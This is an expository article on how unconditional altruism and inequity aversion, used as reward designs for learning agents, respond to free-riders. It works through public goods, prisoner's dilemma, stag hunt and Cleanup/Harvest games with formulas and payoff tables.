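# Unconditional altruism and inequity aversion as defenses against free-riders

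## Free-riders, cooperators and the games used to study them

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by holding back, but all of them are worse off if everyone holds back than if everyone cooperates. Farmers who share an irrigation system face one each year when it needs maintenance, and so do crews who fish the same waters. An agent cooperates when it gives something up to benefit the group, and defects when it declines to do so. A free-rider is an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without contributing its share.

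Designers of artificial agents have two well-known ways to make an agent cooperate in such situations. They can add a fixed share of the other agents' reward to its own (unconditional altruism), or subtract a penalty whenever its reward differs from theirs (inequity aversion). Agents built in these two ways can behave quite differently alongside a free-rider, as a few small games show.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two outcomes that the same incentives can lead to. Sometimes everyone holds back and the good is never produced, which leaves nothing for anyone to free-ride on. In other cases, some members contribute and the rest enjoy the good without contributing. The entry also distinguishes contributions that involve giving something up, such as military service, from those that involve restraint, such as limiting pollution. The tragedy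 of the commons, in which unrestricted use depletes a resource open to all, is a failure of restraint.

A cooperator beside a free-rider can subsidize it by continuing to contribute, withdraw by no longer contributing, or punish it by giving up some of its own reward to lower the free-rider's. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, uses "subsidizer" in much the same sense, for a strategy that shares with an exploiter. In Glass's game, each player in turn divides a sum of money after reading the other's strategy, and a player who always keeps everything earns more than the baseline only through subsidizers. Subsidizing therefore keeps free-riding profitable, in addition to reducing the subsidizer's own reward.

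### Rewards and social preferences

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes some of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions, and training adjusts this policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards, usually with a discount on later ones. A selfish learner trains only on the reward that the environment pays to it. To give the agent a social preference, the designer adds a second term to that reward, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, set out:

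reward used in training = environment reward + term computed from the other agents' rewards

The learning algorithm stays the same and treats the total reward as if all of it came from the environment. The added term prescribes no particular action. Whether the agent subsidizes, withdraws or punishes depends on what it discovers during training, and it may not discover a response that its preference would favor.

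Team reward, which trains every agent on the sum or mean of all rewards, is a simple form of unconditional altruism. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) compares it with selfish training in Coins, a game in which each of two players has a color. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their color. Selfish agents learned to take every coin, while pairs trained on the sum of both rewards took only coins of their own color.

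Collective return is the sum of the rewards that the environment gives to all agents, not counting any reward that agents get from their social preferences. If those counted, a designer could raise a group's score just by making its members care more about one another. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, divide the sum by the length of the episode, while Du and colleagues divide it by the number of agents. Neither choice changes which of two groups did better if the groups are the same size and are compared over the same period.

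### A public goods game with four players

The standard laboratory model is the public goods game. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave their subjects, each of four players receives 20 units and decides, at the same time as the others, how many to put into a common project. Every unit in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four, contributor or not. If player i contributes gᵢ, its payoff is

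20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

The figure 0.4 is the marginal return, m, which is the amount each member receives for every unit anyone contributes. With n players, the game is a social dilemma when m lies between 1/n and 1 (*The dual-process approach to human sociality*, 2019). Because m is below 1, a contributor loses 0.6 on each unit. The group still gains, since m is above 1/n (0.25 with four players) and each unit returns 1.6 in total. This is true whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about its own payoff contributes nothing, while the group total is highest when everyone contributes everything.

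The game is simpler if players must contribute all or nothing, as in *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation* (Molenmaker, Gross and colleagues, 2023). Each contribution of 20 then returns 8 to every member. With k free-riders, the 4 − k contributors each earn 8(4 − k), while each free-rider earns 20 + 8(4 − k).

| Free-riders (k) | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Collective return |
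|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 1 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 4 | – | 20 | 80 |

Strictly, the four players in the last row are not free-riding, since nobody is contributing. A player who stops contributing moves the group down one row. That player keeps 20 but loses the 8 that the contribution would have returned, for a net gain of 12. The other three players lose 8 each, so the collective return falls by 12.

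Suppose there is one free-rider. If the three contributors keep contributing, they earn 24 each and the free-rider earns 44. If one contributor withdraws, its payoff rises to 36 and the other two drop to 16 each. If all three withdraw, everyone earns 20, so the free-rider loses 24 and each former contributor loses 4. A contributor therefore gains by withdrawing alone, but all three lose slightly if they withdraw together.

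Punishment requires a second stage, in which Fehr and Gächter showed players what each group member had contributed and let them buy punishment points against one another. Each point removed a tenth of the target's payoff from the first stage. The first point cost the buyer 1 unit, and ten points against the same player cost 30. Molenmaker and colleagues used simpler pricing, in which each unit spent on punishment removes 3 from the target and so lowers the collective return by 4. A selfish player who will not meet the same people again has no reason to pay, because the player loses the money and any improvement in the target's behavior benefits somebody else.

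A player who contributes nothing may be a free-rider or may have nothing to give. Molenmaker and colleagues gave each participant no endowment in 15% of the rounds and kept this private, so that a player who saw a zero contribution could not tell which was the case. An agent that reacts only to contributions or payoffs will treat the two cases alike.

### Three meanings of "exploited"

Researchers often write that free-riders exploit cooperators, but they measure this against different things, and the measures can disagree about the same outcome.

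One way to judge whether contributors are exploited is to compare their earnings with the free-rider's. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) study the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma in which each player cooperates or defects in every round. They call a strategy a "rival" if it never earns less than its co-player in the long run, whatever the co-player does. By this standard, contributors to the public good are exploited whenever there is a free-rider, because they always earn 20 less than the free-rider does. The standard is an odd goal by itself, since unconditional defection meets it. It is also hard to combine with cooperation. Among the 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds, Murase and Baek count only eight that never fall behind and also reliably sustain mutual cooperation with a copy of themselves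 when players occasionally make mistakes.

A cooperator's payoff can also be compared with what it would earn if everyone defected. Lerer and Peysakhovich do this with a metric they call Safety, which is an agent's payoff against a defector minus a defector's payoff against another defector. In Coins, their unconditional cooperators scored −58, while agents that answered defection with a period of defection scored −16. In the public goods game, contributors earn 24 beside one free-rider and 16 beside two, compared with 20 under universal defection. A contributor earns more than under universal defection as long as m times the number of contributors exceeds 1, so with m = 0.4 at least three must contribute. Du and colleagues call this threshold the minimum viable coalition size. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma the threshold is always two, and a lone cooperator earns less than both its partner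 and what it would get under mutual defection. These two kinds of exploitation therefore occur together in that game and can be told apart only in larger groups.

Another approach compares a player's payoff with what it could get by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reproduces earlier results on poker games, uses NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best reply. In two-player games, the average per player is called "exploitability". In the public goods game, every contributor could gain 12 by stopping, however many free-riders there are. NashConv is therefore 48 when all four players contribute and zero when nobody does, which makes full cooperation the worst outcome and universal defection the best. The measure suits poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In a social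 dilemma, it mostly measures the private gains that cooperators pass up, so it would indicate "exploitation" even in a group with no free-riders.

A contributor in a group with one free-rider therefore earns 20 less than the free-rider, 4 more than under universal defection, and 12 less than it would if it stopped contributing. Whether it needs protection depends on which of these comparisons its designer cares about. A contributor that withdraws alone is no longer at a disadvantage on any of them, but it leaves the other two contributors worse off than if everyone had defected.

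### Cleanup and Harvest

Cooperating in most social dilemmas outside the laboratory takes a series of actions, rather than the single decision of the public goods game, so an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. A sequential social dilemma is a game over many steps in which cooperation and defection are learned policies. Hughes and colleagues' definition for groups has three conditions. First, players must do better when all cooperate than when all defect. Second, they must do better when all cooperate than when they cooperate alone. Third, defection must earn a player more than cooperation when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. The four-player public goods game meets all three conditions. If no one else contributes, a player earns 8 by contributing and 20 by not contributing. If the other three contribute, those payoffs are 32 and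 44.

Hughes and colleagues studied two such games, Cleanup and Harvest, each with five agents on a two-dimensional grid. Each agent sees only the part of the grid around it and earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

Cleanup is a public goods game in which agents contribute labor. Apples grow in a field, but their growth depends on a river elsewhere on the map. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each time step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing at 40%. Episodes start at that level, so no agent can earn a reward until one cleans the river. Cleaning itself earns no reward, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) points out that an agent cannot pick apples while it cleans. Agents who stay in the field can eat the apples that grow as a result of the cleaning.

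In Harvest, the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two steps of the spot: zero if there are none, 0.005 per time step if there is one, 0.02 if there are two, and 0.05 if there are three or more. A patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the game resets, after 1,000 steps. Each agent does best in the short run by eating quickly, but the group does best if its members cooperate by leaving enough apples for the patch to regrow.

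Agents in both games can also fire a fining beam at one another. A hit reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, while a miss has no effect on reward. This punishment is far stronger than the 1-to-3 punishment in Molenmaker and colleagues' experiment, and far more wasteful per use, because each hit lowers the collective return by as much as the loss of 51 apples. A group can therefore preserve its apples through fines and still have a poor collective return.

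Cleanup and Harvest are too complicated for anyone to work out the payoffs by hand, so Hughes and colleagues tested by experiment whether they are social dilemmas. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean, which forced those agents to free-ride, and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cooperation. In Harvest, they forced some agents to cooperate by preventing them from picking apples where few were left. They then plotted the average returns of cooperators and defectors against the number of cooperators, and the curves met the definition of a social dilemma in both games.

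Results from different papers are not always comparable, because the rules vary. In the Cleanup of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), firing the cleaning beam reduces an agent's reward by 1, and the penalty beam also removes its target from play for 25 steps. The Harvest of *Gossip Agents* (2026) replaces the fine with a beam that temporarily removes its target. This matters for claims about punishment, because an agent that removes a competitor has more apples to itself, so even a selfish learner has a reason to fire. *Gossip Agents* describes earlier work in which learners did use the beam this way, and the apples lasted because fewer agents were left to eat them. Under the fining rules, the agent that fires loses reward and its target stays in the game, so the firing agent benefits only if others change their behavior.

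Researchers still use both games, now with language models as players. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) added hidden rules that agents must work out as they play, such as which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. When five different models played together, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, one cooperative agent sustained the public good in the Cleanup variant, though this reduced its own return. In the Harvest variant, one cooperative agent could not prevent depletion. The games' basic rules may explain the difference. In Cleanup, a clean river stays useful however selfishly the other agents behave, whereas in Harvest, others can eat the apples that one agent leaves on the tree.

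## Altruism with a fixed weight on others' reward

How much an unconditional altruist gives up for others depends on its altruism weight, w, the fixed number by which it multiplies their rewards. In a group of n agents, agent i maximizes

Uᵢ = rᵢ + w × (sum of rⱼ over the n − 1 other agents),

where r is the reward that the environment pays. At w = 0 the agent is selfish. At w = 1 it counts everyone's reward equally with its own, which is team reward. A negative weight describes spite, and a weight above 1 describes an agent that puts others ahead of itself.

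Suppose an action costs the agent some of its own reward and benefits the others. The altruist takes it if

w ≥ (cost to itself) / (total gain to the others).

An agent with a weight of 1 or less on others' reward therefore makes a sacrifice only when the others gain at least as much as it loses. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give this as a reason not to use a weight above 1, since a more selfless agent may learn a policy that is bad for both itself and the group.

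### The same weight on different scales

Researchers write this preference in several ways, so a reported weight of 0.5 can describe quite different agents. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses the form above for two players. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) puts the weight on the mean of the others' rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer weight the agent's own reward by 1 − α and its partner's by α. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds to each agent's reward a fraction of the whole group's reward, including the agent's own. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023), agents keep a share of their reward and divide the rest equally among the others.

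Multiplying a utility by a positive constant does not change which action is best, so all five forms can be converted to w. In the table, x stands for the number each paper reports. The third row extends Peysakhovich and Lerer's two-player form to larger groups by using the sum of the others' rewards.

| Source | The agent maximizes | w equals | x that gives w = 0.5 with four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
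| Hashidate | own + x × sum of others | x | 0.5 |
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | own + x × mean of others | x/(n − 1) | 1.5 |
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | (1 − x) × own + x × others | x/(1 − x) | 1/3 |
| Apt and Schäfer | own + x × sum of everyone | x/(1 + x) | 1 |
| Willis and colleagues | x × own + (1 − x) × mean of others | (1 − x)/((n − 1)x) | 0.4 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis describe an agent with x = 1 as valuing its own and others' welfare equally, but x is the weight on the others' average reward. In a group of four, this agent therefore gives each of the others only a third of the weight it gives itself. The four agents share a single objective only at x = 3.

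The last row also differs in substance because Willis and colleagues' agents sign a contract and actually hand over reward, which changes the incentives of everyone who signs. An altruist's weight on others' reward changes only its own incentives, so a free-rider beside it remains as selfish as before.

### Contributing beside any number of free-riders

In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit loses 1 − m, and each of the n − 1 others gains m. The altruist therefore contributes if

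w ≥ (1 − m) / (m(n − 1)).

With four players and m = 0.4, this is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. Apt and Schäfer derive the same threshold but express it as a weight on the group total. For the same game, in which contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and divided among four players, their formula gives a weight of 1, which converts to w = 0.5.

Other players' contributions do not appear in the formula because they add the same amount to the altruist's utility whether or not it contributes. The next table shows this for an altruist with w = 0.6 in the all-or-nothing version of the game, where each contribution is 20.

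| Other players who contribute | Utility if the altruist contributes | Utility if it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 79.2 | 76.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 58.4 | 56.0 | 2.4 |

Contributing is better for the altruist by 2.4 in every row. It gives up 12 and the other three gain 24 between them, which it weights by 0.6, so the net benefit is 0.6 × 24 − 12 = 2.4. In the last row, the entire 24 goes to free-riders. The altruist would earn more by joining them, but it still prefers to contribute because it gives a free-rider's gain the same weight as a contributor's.

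An agent with a weight below the threshold also behaves the same way whatever the others do. With w = 0.4, it contributes nothing even when the other three contribute everything, and an observer could not tell it from a selfish player. In this game, an agent with a fixed weight is therefore either an unconditional contributor or an unconditional free-rider.

Whether a given weight leads a player to contribute or free-ride can depend on the size of the group. If m stays at 0.4, the threshold falls to about 0.17 with ten players, because one contribution benefits more people. If instead the group always multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides the result, each member's share shrinks as the group grows. The threshold then rises to 0.58 with ten players and approaches 0.625 in very large groups, so an altruist with w = 0.55 would contribute in a group of four but free-ride in a group of ten.

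### Why an altruist rarely punishes

When an altruist punishes a free-rider, it gives up some of its own reward and also counts a fraction w of the target's loss as its own. If giving up 1 unit removes 3 from the target, the altruist's utility falls by 1 + 3w, or 2.5 at w = 0.5, while a selfish player's would fall by only 1. In Cleanup and Harvest, hitting a player with the fining beam lowers the same altruist's utility by 1 + 50w = 26. Nothing offsets these losses, because the altruist's utility doesn't depend on the gap between the free-rider's reward and its own.

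People show a weak version of this reluctance. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) cites an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which more altruistic American students punished low contributors less. Students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment, on average.

Hwang and Bowles then model a group whose members are both altruistic and inclined to punish. The weight that a member puts on another's payoff is a + λb, where a is unconditional altruism, λ is the strength of reciprocity, and b runs from −1 for someone who contributes nothing to +1 for someone who contributes fully. Members punish when this weight is negative. With λ = 0.4 and no altruism, they punish anyone who contributes less than half. At a = 0.2 the cut-off drops to a quarter, and at a = 0.4 even a complete free-rider goes unpunished. Over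 a middle range of altruism, members contribute just enough to avoid punishment, so making everyone more altruistic lowers contributions. Above that range, members' concern for others raises contributions again.

An altruist that looks ahead may still punish if this changes later behavior. Suppose a fine of 12, equal to what a free-rider gains by not contributing, turns the free-rider into a contributor. At the 1-to-3 price, the fine costs the punisher 4, and an altruist with w = 0.5 counts a total loss of 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10. In each later round, the altruist earns 8 more, the two other members gain 8 each and the former free-rider gives up 12. The altruist's utility rises by 8 + 0.5 × (16 − 12) = 10 per round, so it recovers the loss after one round and has a net gain from the second. A selfish player who looked equally far ahead would lose 4 once and gain 8 in each later round, and would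 have the stronger motive to punish.

In a larger group the comparison can reverse. With ten members and the same marginal return, eight others benefit from the new contribution, and the altruist's gain per round is 8 + 0.5 × (64 − 12) = 34. The selfish player's is still 8. Hwang and Bowles accept that altruism might increase such strategic punishment, but they doubt that it is why people punish. They point to an experiment by Fudenberg and Pathak in which subjects paid to punish low contributors even though the targets would not learn of it until the game ended.

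### A fixed weight does not mean fixed behavior

The public goods game is unusual in that contributing lowers a player's own reward by one fixed amount and raises the others' reward by another, whatever the others do. In many other games, the ratio between these amounts depends on the other players' actions, so an altruist with a constant weight changes its behavior in response to theirs.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The altruist's utilities are:

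| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist cooperates | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Altruist defects | 5 | 1 + w |

Cooperating with a defector lowers the altruist's reward by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so it is worthwhile once the weight w reaches 1/4. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the altruist's reward by 2 and raises the partner's by only 3, so w must reach 2/3. Hashidate's general expressions for the two cut-offs give the same values.

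An agent whose weight lies between these values cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) calls such agents "conditional defectors". They behave this way because helping a defector raises its payoff a lot and lowers their own only a little, while a cooperator is already doing fairly well and helping it further would lower their own payoff a lot.

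Suppose two agents with w = 0.5 meet. If both cooperate, each can raise its utility from 4.5 to 5 by defecting. If both defect, each can raise it from 1.5 to 2.5 by cooperating. They settle when one cooperates and the other defects, with rewards of 0 and 5, so one exploits the other even though both have the same fairly generous preferences. The cooperator does not switch because mutual defection would raise its own reward from 0 to 1 but lower its partner's from 5 to 1. The collective return is 5, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection.

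A small change in the payoffs reverses the pattern. If mutual cooperation pays 4 and mutual defection pays 2, with the other payoffs as before, cooperating with a cooperator requires w of at least 1/4, and cooperating with a defector requires at least 2/3. The same agent with w = 0.5 now cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, without any rule about fairness or retaliation. Two such agents can sustain mutual cooperation, but they can also get stuck in mutual defection. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) shows that in some games a population of altruists can settle in a worse state than selfish agents would reach.

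Some prisoner's dilemmas have no in-between range. In Willis and colleagues' example, with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Both thresholds are therefore 1/3, so the altruist behaves as rigidly as in the public goods game.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on training language-model agents, describes an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once there is evidence that its partner is uncooperative. By that standard, an altruist with w = 0.5 is robust in the game with payoffs 5, 4, 2 and 0, but not in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A designer who does not know the payoffs in advance cannot choose a weight that guarantees the agent will stop cooperating with free-riders and cooperate with everyone else.

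Conditional behavior of this kind can make altruism advantageous. Salahshour and Couzin simulate agents that can see each other's altruism and that reproduce according to the game's actual payoffs. When defecting against a cooperator yields a payoff of 5, cooperation evolves if mutual cooperation yields more than 4. More altruistic agents cooperate more and receive more cooperation, because others withhold it from selfish agents. This result depends on agents recognizing altruism, which Salahshour and Couzin assume they can do.

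An altruist may leave a free-rider the entire return from a shared resource. In a game that Apt and Schäfer analyze, each agent takes a fraction of a common resource and earns that fraction multiplied by the fraction that remains. The collective return is highest, at 0.25, when the agents together take half. Two selfish agents take a third each and earn 0.11 each. An agent with w = 1 cares only about the collective return, so it takes whatever brings the combined amount to half. It takes 0.2 if its partner takes 0.3, and 0.1 if its partner takes 0.4. A selfish partner does best by taking the full half, in which case the altruist takes nothing and the free-rider gets the whole 0.25.

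Lowering the weight w below 1 does not solve the problem in this game, because the best outcome is then not an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer show this for every finite weight on the group total, which corresponds to w below 1. Agents still take somewhat too much, even when all of them are altruists.

### Stag hunts, where altruism can benefit the altruist

The case for making a single agent altruistic is strongest where its partner has nothing to gain by exploiting it. Peysakhovich and Lerer study stag hunts, in which two players can hunt a stag together or forage separately. In their basic version, a successful joint hunt pays each player 2, and foraging pays 1 whatever the partner does. A player who hunts alone gets a lower payoff, g, which the researchers vary. Hunting together and foraging separately are both equilibria, and both players prefer the joint hunt. But if a player doubts that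 its partner will hunt, it will forage to be safe, which gives the partner more reason for doubt.

Peysakhovich and Lerer model this with players who hold a belief p, the probability that the partner will hunt. Each player chooses the better action given its belief, observes what the partner does and adjusts p in that direction. With the payoffs above, a player hunts if p is at least

(1 − g) / ((1 + w)(2 − g)).

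If hunting alone pays −2, a selfish player needs to be 75% confident that its partner will hunt. A player with w = 1 needs only 37.5%, because it also considers that its partner could end up hunting alone if it forages. The paper's theorem states that raising either player's altruism enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting. The altruist hunts on weaker evidence, and seeing this makes its partner confident enough to hunt too.

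Suppose g = −2 and each player's starting belief is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both players are selfish, there is a 6% chance that both start above their thresholds, which guarantees that they end up hunting, and a 56% chance that both start below, which guarantees that they end up foraging. Otherwise, the outcome depends on who adjusts faster. If one player has w = 1, the chances of guaranteed hunting and guaranteed foraging become 16% and 28%. If both do, they become 39% and 14%.

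According to the theorem, a sufficiently altruistic player can also bring about the joint hunt by itself, whatever the starting beliefs. In this version of the game, the player would have to give no weight at all to its own reward. A lone hunter does nothing for a partner who forages, so no finite w makes hunting alone worthwhile. A more moderate altruist can guarantee the joint hunt only in stag hunts where the forager benefits from the other player's attempt.

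When the pair ends up hunting, the altruist earns 2 instead of 1 in environment reward, so even a designer who cares only about that agent's earnings may want to make it altruistic. In experiments with learning agents on the basic game, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that one altruist with w = 1 helped almost as much as two, but did not always succeed.

With more players, the influence of a single altruist depended on its position. In five-agent star networks, where four agents each played only with the one in the center, making the central agent altruistic greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five played with one another, a single altruist had little influence. Even groups made up entirely of altruists coordinated poorly in a "weak-link" game, in which five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and the lowest effort determines what everyone receives.

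The size of the weight may partly explain that last result. For these groups, Peysakhovich and Lerer combined each agent's reward with the average over all five players. If the two parts count equally, w is 1/6, far below the w = 1 of team reward. An agent that raises the group's lowest effort by one step then counts only a third of the benefit it would count at w = 1. They considered using the sum instead of the average, but noted that an agent in a large group would then almost ignore its own reward.

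They also tested multi-step games with agents that learned from screen pixels. In their Harvest game, which is different from the one with regrowing apples, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. One altruist was enough to improve results, since an agent that waits makes it easy for its partner to discover the value of waiting. A single altruist helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent. Early in training, the agent being chased tends to run into the stag while its partner is elsewhere, so even an altruist learns to keep away from the stag. When both agents were altruists, each also had a reason to protect the other from being caught alone, and they did better.

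All of this depends on there being no temptation to defect. In a stag hunt, the best reply to a hunter is to hunt, so a selfish partner that learns how the altruist behaves will join in. But in a prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, so the partner learns to exploit the altruist. Peysakhovich and Lerer make this point themselves and recommend considering conditional cooperation in games where defection is tempting.

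They also note that when an agent's actions have little effect on others, adding the others' rewards to its own mostly adds noise, which can slow learning. The partner must also be able to adapt. If it never learns to hunt, an altruist keeps trying for longer than a selfish agent would, and receives the lone hunter's payoff each time.

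## How payoff gaps make an inequity-averse agent withdraw or punish

An altruist with a fixed weight treats a free-rider in the public goods game exactly as it treats a contributor, because its utility doesn't depend on who earns more. Inequity aversion makes utility depend on exactly that. The standard model dates from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, used it to explain why people in laboratory games sometimes share, sometimes punish and sometimes look entirely selfish. In a group of n players, player i maximizes

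Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where r is again the environment reward and both sums run over the other players.

The first term is player i's own reward. The second is a penalty equal to α, the disadvantageous inequity aversion, times the average amount by which the other n − 1 players are ahead of player i, counting zero for anyone who is not ahead. The third is the corresponding penalty for the amounts by which player i is ahead, with β, the advantageous inequity aversion, in place of α. Averaging keeps the penalties from growing just because the group is larger.

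In the all-or-nothing game with one free-rider, the three contributors earn 24 each and the free-rider earns 44. A contributor with α = 1 is 20 behind one of the three other players, so its penalty is 20/3 and its utility is about 17.3. The free-rider is 20 ahead of all three others, so with β = 0.8 its penalty would be 16 and its utility would be 28.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 but below 1, and that α is at least as large as β. They find β = 1 implausible because such a player would throw away a dollar to reduce its lead by a dollar. They set no upper limit on α. Each player compares only its own payoff with those of others, so a gap between two other players doesn't bother it. The model leaves out intentions, so a player reacts the same way to a gap caused by free-riding as to one caused by luck. Hughes and colleagues use the same utility function for learning agents,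 with rewards smoothed over time.

### A weight that changes sign

With two players, both designs fit a single formula:

U = (1 − v) × own reward + v × other's reward.

*Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) introduced a similar form, with one weight for a player who is ahead and another for a player who is behind. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) uses it to compare the main models in the field. An unconditional altruist has the same v in both positions, w/(1 + w). For an inequity-averse agent that is behind, own − α × (other − own) rearranges to (1 + α) × own − α × other, so v is −α. When the agent is ahead, the same step gives v = β.

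| | v when ahead | v when behind |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | 0 | 0 |
| Altruist with w = 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Inequity-averse agent with α = 1, β = 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |

Converting v back to an altruism weight, v/(1 − v), shows how much the agent's behavior depends on whether it is ahead or behind. When the agent in the last row is ahead, it acts like an altruist with w = 4 and would give up 1 unit to raise the other player's reward by only 0.25. When it is behind, it acts like a spiteful agent with w = −0.5 and would give up 1 unit to lower the other player's reward by 2. In general, an agent that is behind will give up 1 unit if doing so lowers the other player's reward by at least (1 + α)/α, which is 3 units at α = 0.5 and 1.25 units at α = 4.

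The ultimatum game shows the effect of the negative weight. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. An altruist accepts any offer, because rejecting it would make both players poorer. An inequity-averse responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is a fifth of the money at α = 1/3 and a third at α = 1. Rejection punishes the proposer, since the responder gives up a small amount to make the proposer lose a larger one.

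### Why one free-rider is enough to end cooperation

Suppose all four players in the public goods game contribute fully, and one considers contributing one unit less. Its own reward would rise by 1 − m = 0.6 and everyone else's would fall by m = 0.4, which would put it exactly 1 unit ahead of each of the others, at a penalty of β. It therefore continues to contribute if β is at least 1 − m, or

m + β ≥ 1.

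Fehr and Schmidt prove that when m = 0.4, a player with β below 0.6 contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Each unit contributed returns m to the player and reduces its average lead by at most 1, so the benefit is at most m + β, which is less than the unit the player gives up.

Now suppose k of the other players free-ride and the rest contribute. A contributor that holds back one unit still gains 1 − m. It also closes the gap to each of the k free-riders by 1 unit, which saves it αk/(n − 1), and moves 1 unit ahead of the n − k − 1 other contributors, which costs it β(n − k − 1)/(n − 1). It continues to contribute only if that cost is at least as large as the two gains together. This simplifies to

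k/(n − 1) ≤ (m + β − 1)/(α + β),

which is the condition Fehr and Schmidt give for an equilibrium in which some players contribute and others free-ride. The left side is the share of free-riders among the agent's partners. With α = 1 and β = 0.8, the right side is 0.2/1.8 = 0.11. One free-rider among three partners is a share of 0.33, so the agent stops contributing.

The next table gives this agent's utility in the all-or-nothing game.

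| Other players who contribute | Utility if the agent contributes | Utility if it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.0 | 28.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 25.3 | −8 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22.7 | −20 |
| 0 | −12.0 | 20.0 | −32 |

For the altruist with w = 0.6, the last column was 2.4 in every row. For the inequity-averse agent, it falls by 12 with each additional free-rider. Stopping always raises the agent's own reward by 12, but each additional free-rider means one fewer player the agent would be ahead of if it stopped and one more it would be behind if it kept contributing.

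Withdrawal also spreads, because once one of the three contributors stops, the other two move down a row and have a stronger reason to stop. When all three have withdrawn, each earns 4 less than when they all subsidized the free-rider, but its utility has risen from 17.3 to 20 because the payoff gap is gone.

The altruist's threshold is a special case of the same calculation. If the agent keeps its weight on others at β when it is behind instead of switching to −α, the number of free-riders cancels out and the condition becomes β ≥ 0.6 in every row. In a group of four, that converts to w = 0.5, the altruist's threshold in this game. An inequity-averse agent with β = 0.6 and an altruist with w = 0.5 make the same choice when everyone else contributes, but different choices when someone free-rides.

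The altruist and the inequity-averse agent can also differ when nobody free-rides completely. If the other three each contribute 10 of their 20 units, the inequity-averse agent with α = 1 and β = 0.8 also contributes 10. Each unit up to that point lowers its payoff by 0.6 but reduces its lead over the others by 1, which is worth 0.8 to it. Any further unit would still lower its payoff by 0.6 and would put it 1 unit further behind the others. An altruist with w = 0.6 contributes all 20.

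Fehr and Schmidt show that, as long as α is at least as large as β, the share of free-riders a contributor can tolerate among the other players is always below m/2. In a group of four, cooperation can therefore survive one free-rider only if m is above 2/3. With m = 0.4, one player who never contributes is enough to stop the other three, however much they dislike being ahead. If α is smaller than β, there are a few exceptions at this m, but only with β at least 0.9 and α below 0.2. An agent with β = 0.8 withdraws beside one free-rider even if α is zero, because getting ahead of two contributors bothers it less than getting ahead of three.

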